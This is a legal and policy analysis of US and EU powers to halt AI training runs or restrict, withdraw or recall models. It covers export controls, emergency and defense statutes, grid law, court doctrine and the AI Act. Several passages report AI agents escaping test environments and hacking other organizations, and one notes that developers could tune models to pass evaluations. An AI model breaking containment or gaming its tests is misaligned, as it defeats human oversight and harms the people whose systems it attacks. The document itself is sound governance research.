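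The legal grounds were also odd, because Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country. In a letter, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The export statute exempts Commerce from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left a judge little reason to rule on the challenge.

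It would be hard to stop a training run at the reference facility with an export order. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law, but a control on weights would apply only to staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Losing them could badly disrupt a run, especially if they included the engineers who knew how to fix it, but the remaining staff could lawfully continue. The June letter did not idle any machines, since it named two finished models and left Anthropic free to use the same chips for other work, including training a successor.

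### Licensing by letter

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as stopping short of formal licensing. On June 8, an article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately thwart any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Four days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic that lasted 18 days.

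OpenAI's experience is stronger evidence that something like licensing had begun. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat behind such requests. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, but he objects to giving them that power without published standards or court review. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework was still secret in October and that it was unclear which models it covered.

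One order and one request are little evidence of a system, but Conner is right about the pressure. OpenAI also had less recourse than Anthropic, because it received only a request, which is not a final agency action.

Secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company. In August the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a letter from five senators asking how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal. They also called for a statutory framework. Anthropic, too, wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases.

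### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest."

US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A similar order could bar the reference facility's operator from serving a named foreign developer. The operator would then have to end that developer's training run, even though the chips are in Texas and were never exported.

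An American tenant would be much harder to reach. Government lawyers could look for a foreign lender or shareholder, and a site with financing as layered as Lake Mariner's might well have one, but they would still need a foreign threat. A plot by foreign spies to steal the model might qualify, but an American developer losing control of its own system would not, at least until someone abroad exploited it.

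IEEPA also bars the President from restricting "informational materials," a limit known as the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay says this limit arguably covers Fable and its outputs. It also finds Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, a poor fit because it was designed to target imports. The Supreme Court's ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs is another reason to expect judges to resist a creative reading.

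### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require companies to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. Many of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, so officials would first have to check that they were still in force.

Suppose the Pentagon needed computing to search military software for vulnerabilities. It could place a priority order for the reference facility's entire capacity, and the operator would have to displace the tenant's training run. The government would pay about $30 million a day for the computing at the working price. The chips would keep running, and the tenant could resume its run elsewhere if it found the capacity.

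Commerce's regulations under the act come closer to a halt power because they allow allocation directives requiring a company to stop producing something or to divert a facility to another use. But these directives are meant to get scarce resources to defense work. The President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption. Advanced chips might meet that test, but ordering them left idle because a model looked dangerous would not supply the military with anything, and a court could fairly call the order a misuse of the act.

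The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to require reports on large training runs and safety tests, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Such reports could give officials grounds for a halt, but the power to collect them does not authorize officials to stop a run.

### Cutting the electricity

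Electricity law has the most direct physical effect on a data center, but its triggers concern the condition of the grid, regardless of what the machines are computing.

**Texas Senate Bill 6**, enacted in 2025, covers customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, and the reference facility would draw more than thirteen times that. When the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, expects to have to cut off customers, it can have the local utility direct a large customer with backup generators to use them or reduce its demand. Large loads connected after December 31, 2025, must also have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during forced outages.

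A site with enough generators could keep training throughout the emergency. Other sites would lose the work done since their last save, but they could restart once ERCOT had spare power, even if nobody had fixed the model.

**Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act** lets the energy secretary order companies nationwide to generate, deliver or transmit power in wartime, or as required in an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes." The secretary can do this without notice or a hearing. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used this section to let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers. That freed grid power for other customers without requiring the data centers to stop computing.

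A court would probably limit "other causes" to emergencies in the power supply because the phrase follows a list of shortages, though a lawyer might argue that it includes a dangerous AI model. The remedies also fit poorly, since they mostly make companies provide electricity, not withhold it from a chosen customer. The department has extended its temporary authority through successive 90-day orders, which kept the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open after its planned closure in May 2025.

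**Section 215A**, which Congress added in 2015, comes closest to covering an AI incident. The President must first declare a grid security emergency in writing, meaning that an attack on the grid or a severe geomagnetic storm is under way or imminent. The energy secretary can then order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures. Orders last up to 15 days, and the President can extend them for 15 days at a time.

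According to the senators' August letter, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. If a model running at the reference facility did the same to a grid operator, the secretary could plausibly order the facility off the grid. But section 215A covers a "malicious act" that uses electronic communication, and nobody has decided whether an AI system can commit one without a human attacker. Section 215A would not apply if the model attacked a hospital or a bank.

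An order under section 215A would also have to cover any on-site gas turbines, such as those at Abilene. The table adds section 706, the wartime communications power, for comparison.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Target | Could it halt a domestic training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Exports, and releases to foreign nationals | Not directly; US staff could continue |
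| IEEPA | President | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Property and dealings with a foreign interest | Probably for a foreign tenant; doubtful for an American one |
| Defense Production Act | President, often through Commerce | National defense need | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | It could displace a run to make room for defense work |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT, through utilities | Actual or expected forced outages | Customers drawing 75 megawatts or more | Briefly, if the site lacked backup power |
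| Section 202(c) | Energy secretary | War or an electricity emergency | Generation, delivery and transmission of power | Only as a side effect |
| Section 215A | Energy secretary, after the President declares an emergency | Attack on the grid or a geomagnetic storm, actual or imminent | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | Plausibly, if the facility endangered the grid |
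| Section 706 | President | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Wire communication facilities | Doubtful; it could more easily cut the site's outside connections |

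## How courts limit agency claims to new power

An official who uses an old law to stop AI computing, as the commerce secretary did with export controls in June 2026, may have to persuade a judge that Congress granted the power. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made this harder. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable. They also look for clear wording from Congress before letting an agency claim a power of great economic or political significance.

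### The end of Chevron deference

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies an advantage in these disputes. The case concerned what counts as a "stationary source" of pollution under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let states treat all the polluting equipment at a plant as a single source. The Supreme Court set out two steps for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if she would have read the statute differently.

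In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law," so judges must determine the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. If a regulator first claimed in 2026 that a 1970 statute covered AI, its reading would meet neither condition.

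Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that, after the ruling, courts must still give significant deference to agencies' fact-finding and discretionary decisions. A judge would decide for herself whether a statute covered AI training, but she would be much more reluctant to reject an agency's finding that a particular model had escaped its test environment.

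Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The judge then decides the limits of that authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, from nuclear law, companies must notify the NRC of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard," and Congress told the NRC to define such defects by regulation. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also leave an agency some room for judgment.

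A law that let a regulator halt work on a "frontier model, as the regulator defines it by rule" would give the regulator much more discretion than one that left the term undefined, though the regulator still could not define a payroll database as a frontier model.

### What counts as a major question

*Loper Bright* concerns how judges read any statute that an agency administers. The major questions doctrine applies only to unusually important powers. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which concerned President Trump's tariffs, Roberts reviewed earlier cases in which the government had a plausible reading of broad words and still lost. The tariff case ended the same way:

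| Case | What the statute allowed | What the government did | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases | Banned evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Standards for "safe and healthful working conditions" | Required vaccination through a workplace rule | 84 million people |
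| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" | Tried to force a nationwide shift away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency | Canceled student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Power to "regulate … importation" in an emergency | Imposed tariffs on all trading partners | A projected $4 trillion cut in the national deficit |

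The eviction and vaccine cases are probably the closest to AI safety, because in both an agency was trying to prevent deaths. The Court did not question that the eviction ban helped slow the disease. In the vaccine case, it noted that the workplace safety agency had never imposed anything comparable in its half century. An AI regulator could likewise be right about a danger and still lose in court because Congress had not clearly authorized its remedy.

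Justice Neil Gorsuch has identified several clues that help judges decide whether a statute authorizes an agency's action clearly enough. Judges look at whether the agency has found a new power in an old statute and how officials have read that statute in the past. They also look at whether the subject fits the agency's expertise and whether the agency is relying on indirect or very general wording.

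Gorsuch argues that the doctrine protects Congress, because if a court reads a vague statute as giving the President a new power, Congress can usually take it back only by passing a law that the President has every reason to veto. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in the four earlier cases, has argued that Congress uses broad words deliberately, because it cannot foresee every problem and agencies often know more. AI illustrates both concerns, since Congress could not have foreseen frontier models in 1970, but a President who read a 1970 statute as letting him halt AI facilities could use that power against any developer he disliked.

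### How the justices split over tariffs

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, does not authorize tariffs. The decision upheld a ruling against two sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). By then the government had collected more than $200 billion.

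Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine: Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Kagan counted nine verbs in IEEPA's main provision, such as "block" and "prohibit," and eleven kinds of transaction, which combine into 99 possible actions. She doubted that "regulate importation" covered raising revenue because none of the other 98 actions does. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They accepted that the doctrine exists but thought IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy it, and they would not apply it to foreign affairs.

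The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, which Congress makes broad on purpose. Roberts disagreed, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. But he pointed out that the Court had already rejected a nearly identical argument in the student debt case, so an AI regulator should not count on an emergency exception.

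How the doctrine applies to foreign affairs is less settled. Roberts answered mainly that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and he did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign countries. Gorsuch would apply it less strictly where the President has constitutional authority of his own, such as command of the armed forces.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the major questions doctrine now appears weaker. The three justices who used it disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly, while Barrett treats it as common sense about how people delegate, so she would accept less obvious clues in the statute. But the three dissenters have joined major questions decisions before, so six of the nine justices accept the doctrine in some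 form.

### One facility, under a general safety statute

Three hypothetical orders show how these cases might apply to AI. In the first, an old law lets a safety agency order any business to stop using "equipment that endangers the public." A model in training at the reference facility breaks out of its test environment, and the agency orders the operator to stop all computing for three days.

Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would decide for herself whether AI chips can be dangerous equipment. The agency could argue that a machine may be dangerous because of the program controlling it, as an industrial robot can be. The operator would reply that its chips are working as designed, that the danger comes from what the model does over the internet, and that Congress was thinking of boilers and presses. The operator probably has the better reading. If the chips were overheating and might start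 a fire, the agency would have a much stronger case, even though its order would stop the same training run.

The parties would also dispute whether an order against one company can raise a major question. The agency would point out that three lost days cost about $90 million, a tiny fraction of the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case. It would add that the order sets no rule for the industry and that safety regulators routinely close individual workplaces.

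The operator would ask the judge to consider how much power the agency is claiming, because its reading of the law would let it stop any data center in the country. A ninety-day order would cost $2.7 billion, and Roberts described the stakes in *West Virginia* as "billions of dollars." The operator could also use Barrett's example of a babysitter who is given a credit card by a parent and told to make sure the kids have fun. If she takes them to an amusement park for two days, she has exceeded her instructions, even though it is only one trip and the children enjoy it.

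The closest case concerns a license for a single nuclear waste storage site in west Texas. Ho (2023), writing for a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority to license such a site away from a reactor. He added that nuclear waste disposal was an issue of great economic and political significance. Under that approach, a decision about one site can be a major question because its subject is important.

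ISP (2023), the company that held the license, asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that this was not the kind of extraordinary case that triggers the doctrine, because licensing was a settled, decades-old function of the NRC. The Justice Department later told the Supreme Court that the doctrine did not apply.

The case did not settle the point. *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, notes that the panel mentioned the doctrine only in passing, because it found the statutes unambiguous. The Supreme Court then reversed the decision because the challengers had not been parties to the licensing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Tosses Texas Nuclear Storage Suit per High Court* (2025).

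The operator's argument seems stronger against a first order, because the agency would have no history of similar orders to reassure a judge that its power had limits, whereas ISP could cite decades of licensing. But the judge might not need the doctrine, because she could decide that "equipment" does not cover a model's behavior.

### All large training runs, under an emergency statute

Suppose the President declares an emergency because foreign spies are stealing AI models. He then uses IEEPA to impose a 90-day ban on every training run above a set amount of computing. If the order idled computing equal to ten reference facilities, the loss would be about $27 billion.

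The tariff ruling is a limited obstacle to a halt order under IEEPA. The statute does not mention tariffs, but it lets the President "prohibit" the "use" of property, which is what a halt order would do. The main obstacle is still the requirement that the property involve a foreign interest.

The government could try to meet that requirement by pointing to each developer's foreign lenders or shareholders. The major questions doctrine would matter most here, because that argument would turn a sanctions law into a general power to control AI research. The Supreme Court described IEEPA's powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. No President appears to have used those powers to stop a whole line of domestic research.

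The votes are hard to predict. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against the tariffs largely because IEEPA does not mention taxes. That reason would not help a developer challenging a prohibition, and Kagan and Sotomayor have read broad emergency powers generously in the past. The three tariff dissenters would set the doctrine aside in foreign affairs, even for actions with large effects at home. So the government might win a majority if it had solid evidence of foreign theft and limited the order to the developers at risk. A halt covering every developer would be much harder to defend.

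Using the Defense Production Act would raise similar problems. LawAI describes how officials might try to use the act's allocation power to build a partial licensing system. They could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI calls this unprecedentedly aggressive. It found that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and that during the pandemic officials used the act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to restrict production. A judge would notice that history when considering whether the government was claiming a new power under an old statute.

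### One facility, under a compute license law

Finally, suppose Congress has passed a licensing law that lets a regulator order a compute facility to stop training a model that threatens serious harm to the public. The regulator halts one run at the reference facility for three days. The operator could still argue that the halt raises a major question, but Congress would already have given the regulator the power to order it.

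The dispute would be over narrower points. The judge would decide what "training" means, unless Congress had left that definition to the regulator. She would defer more to the regulator's finding about the danger. Other constitutional limits, such as the right to a jury before some penalties, would still apply.

An explicit power also has limits. In the Texas case, the panel found that the NRC's licensing authority did not extend to storage away from reactors. Similarly, a regulator with power to prevent serious harm to the public could not halt a facility over a copyright dispute. If the law mentioned only orders against "a facility," an order halting every licensee on the same day would raise the major questions doctrine again.

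A law that let the regulator revoke a license but did not mention suspending it would leave another gap. The regulator would argue that the power to revoke includes the lesser power to suspend. The government made a similar argument about tariffs, claiming that the power to prohibit imports must include the power to tax them, and lost because taxing is a different kind of power. Suspending a license is much closer to revoking it than taxing imports is to prohibiting them, so the regulator might win, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding the word "suspend" to the law.

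### How much Congress can hand over

Even when a statute clearly grants a power, the Constitution limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. The Supreme Court (2025) explained the limit in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a challenge to the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural areas, schools, hospitals and poor households. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set the fee for early 2022 at 25.2 percent of certain revenues. The challengers argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its taxing power by not capping the fee.

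The Court upheld the program. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle," which generally means making clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. Congress must give more guidance for actions that "affect the entire national economy" than for narrow technical ones. An article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website lists at least four limits in the decision, starting with this proportionality.

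A law that let a regulator "halt AI computing in the public interest" would clearly authorize a halt but give the regulator very little guidance about when to order one. The law might survive a court challenge, since the Supreme Court has almost always found enough guidance in a statute. Relying on that record would be risky, though, because Justice Gorsuch calls the current test relatively lax and wants a stricter one.

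The telephone law is a useful model for technology that changes quickly. Congress described universal service as "an evolving level" of services and let the FCC update it. The FCC must consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether most households already buy it, and whether companies are deploying it. Congress could likewise let an AI regulator raise or lower a compute threshold, as long as the statute listed what the regulator must consider.

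### What the statute has to say

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill. Its time limit is a placeholder.

> (1) The regulator may order the operator or any tenant of a licensed compute facility to stop training or running an AI model, and may make the order effective before a hearing. (2) The regulator must first find that the work creates a material risk of death, serious injury or major damage outside the facility. (3) One order may cover several or all licensed facilities if the regulator makes that finding for each. (4) The regulator must define "AI model" and "compute facility" by rule, considering the amount of computing used, the abilities models have shown in tests and the harm they could cause. (5) An order expires after 30 days unless the regulator renews it on new findings.

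The most important words are "order" and "stop" in part (1), but Congress does not have to use those exact words. Gorsuch wrote that "monetary exactions on foreign imports" would have authorized tariffs just as well as the word "tariff." Here, "suspend" or "halt" would work equally well. "Regulate," "oversee" and "ensure the safety of" are too general. Without part (3), a judge might assume that Congress had only single sites in mind.

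Part (4) expressly gives the regulator power to define terms, which courts respect under *Loper Bright*, and parts (2) and (4) together supply the guidance required under *Consumers' Research*. The time limit in part (5) should also help in court. Roberts noted that when Congress does delegate tariff powers, it sets limits, such as a maximum rate of 15 percent for 150 days. A halt power with similar limits would look like one Congress had considered and meant to grant.

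Drafters often add a catch-all, such as "and take any other action the regulator considers necessary." A catch-all could not replace part (1), but it could support smaller measures. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Supreme Court let the President charge import license fees under a law that allowed him to take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. Roberts distinguished that law from IEEPA partly because the earlier law contained those words and expressly mentioned duties. A catch-all placed after an express halt power could reasonably cover steps such as preserving logs or disconnecting a model from the internet.

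## EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand that a company take a particular AI model off the market. The Commission uses this power mainly through its AI Office. The power covers the supply of models in Europe, so the Commission would have trouble using it against a training run and could not use it against a data center.

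The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2, 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The reference facility could perform that many in well under a day. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks that developers of these models must address. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

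### From an alert to a request

A panel of 60 outside scientists, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert." This requires a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. It must give its facts and reasons. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can also act without one.

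The European Commission would usually begin by asking the developer for documents. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The AI Office can test the model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests (European Commission's *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators seek access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and anything the developer's staff can reach.

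The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) objected to this in its response to a draft, because companies need logs for security. That need is real, but a developer that could watch the tests could also adjust its model to pass them.

The power to act on the results is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate," the Commission may request a developer to:

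- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level; or
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Read literally, the law requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a safety fix but not before it can ask for a recall. A court would probably narrow that gap by applying proportionality, the principle that EU institutions may not go further than their aim requires.

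The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks the promise.

### What the three words mean

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, but not for the models inside them. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it.

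The Act does not define "restrict." According to a glossary from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

If the definitions carry over to models, a restriction might limit a model to vetted customers, as the US government did with Mythos 5 in June 2026. A withdrawal would stop new supply, and a recall would also cut off existing users. A developer that serves a model from its own or rented machines could do any of these quickly, but one that has published the weights could not recall downloaded copies.

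The developer could comply with any of these measures without shutting down any chips. It could block European users and keep the reference facility serving Americans, or use the spare capacity to train its next model.

### If the developer refuses

An Article 93 request carries a statutory penalty for noncompliance, unlike the US government's June 2026 request that OpenAI limit a release. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine on a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing information or access to a model can bring the same fine. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes the developer's obligations as "enforceable" through such requests.

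The Commission cannot itself switch off the model, and Article 101 does not clearly allow it to impose daily penalties for continued refusal. The phrase "periodic penalty payment" appears in the article's rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines.

For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion last year, a fifth of it from the EU, the largest possible fine would be $1.5 billion. That is the cost of 50 days of computing at the reference facility, or less than two months of the developer's EU sales. If its revenue had quadrupled since then, the fine would be under 1 percent of its current revenue. A developer with a very profitable model might well decide to pay the fine rather than comply, although the Commission could try to fine it again if it kept refusing.

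Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The developer then gets much more access to the regulator's file than the recipient of an immediate NRC order does. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, apart from officials' internal papers.

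The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine for not complying with an Article 93 request. The Act has no specific provision for challenging the request itself, so a developer would have to rely on the EU treaties, which let companies ask the court to annul acts that bind them. The threat of a fine should be enough to show that the request is binding. Suing does not suspend the request, but a judge can suspend it while the case continues.

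### How fast the Commission could move

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety enforcement. The most important is the right to at least 10 working days to respond before officials impose a measure. In urgent cases officials can act first, but they must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Shortest time in the rules |
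|---|---|---|
| Information request | A need to assess compliance | Whatever deadline the Commission sets |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Whatever deadline the Commission sets |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | 10 working days, or none if urgent |
| Interim measure | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None stated |
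| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | 21 days after preliminary findings |

On paper, the Commission could request a recall about two weeks after deciding to seek one, or the same day in an emergency. Testing the model first would take longer, because evaluators would need to get access and run tests.

The interim measure is the closest EU equivalent to an order that takes effect immediately. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation provides for it, and the regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement," meaning that, on a first look at the evidence,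 the developer appears to have broken the rules.

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to create this power, because an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements and the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems. It also complained that the draft gave developers no hearing. The second objection is weaker because Article 94 should give them a hearing anyway, at least afterward.

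The first objection is more serious because the Commission based its regulation on two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and neither mentions emergency orders. Its lawyers could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a model's withdrawal and that Article 94 allows for urgent action. But a request under Article 93 is not an order of the kind described in Article 5(3). To fine a developer for disobeying such an order, the Commission would also have to show that the refusal falls within Article 101's list of finable conduct, which does not mention interim measures. The safest course would be to issue an urgent Article 93 request alongside the order.

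Article 5(3) has other weaknesses. It sets no expiry date. It applies only "before opening proceedings," so the Commission could lose its fastest tool by formally opening a case. It also requires an apparent infringement, so it would not cover a model that proved dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule. US bank regulators, by contrast, can stop an imprudent practice that breaks no rule.

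### Stronger powers over products

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law left Articles 90 to 94 and 101 unchanged but gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include the products ChatGPT and Claude.

For these systems the AI Office can order a company to comply, withdraw or recall the product, and inspect the company's premises in the EU. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. For the company with a $50 billion turnover, that is about $6.8 million a day, less than a quarter of the value of a day's computing at the reference facility. Because the penalties continue until the company complies, they are harder to treat as a one-time cost.

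The new powers may have little effect on frontier AI for now. The AI Office uses them to enforce the rules for AI systems, and the main duties for "high-risk" systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028. Also, if a chatbot were banned, its developer could still run the underlying model internally.

### Training, internal use and data centers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time, so a model still in training has not yet been placed on the market. A developer planning a European release must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The developer can learn this before training ends, so the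 Commission may know about a training run that it has no clear power to stop.

Internal use is harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. An exception applies to purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

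The Act treats a company's own use of a system in the EU as putting it into service. If a developer's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased frontier model to write code, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. That argument would probably fail if only engineers in San Francisco used it. The rule about internal processes also comes from a recital, an introductory passage that helps judges interpret the Act but cannot create a duty by itself.

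These rules do not cover data center operators unless they also develop models. A company that only rents out machines does not supply a model, so the Commission cannot send it an Article 93 request. Evaluators can seek access to the hosting infrastructure, but the demand goes to the developer. Under the 2026 amendment, inspectors can seal business premises for as long as an inspection requires. Sealing protects evidence but would not, on its own, let inspectors shut down the computers inside.

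### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these limits concerns AI agents that left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations. By early September the Commission had sent its first information requests under the new powers without naming the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

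*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first round of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

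Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent information requests and was still assessing the replies. More than four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had not publicly asked OpenAI or Anthropic to restrict a model. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, got two of Anthropic's models switched off within hours, though with much less evidence and no hearing.

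The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that it puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during tests. The exemption is useful because developers need to find dangerous behavior before release and might test less if every bad result could lead to a fine.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption always covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect.

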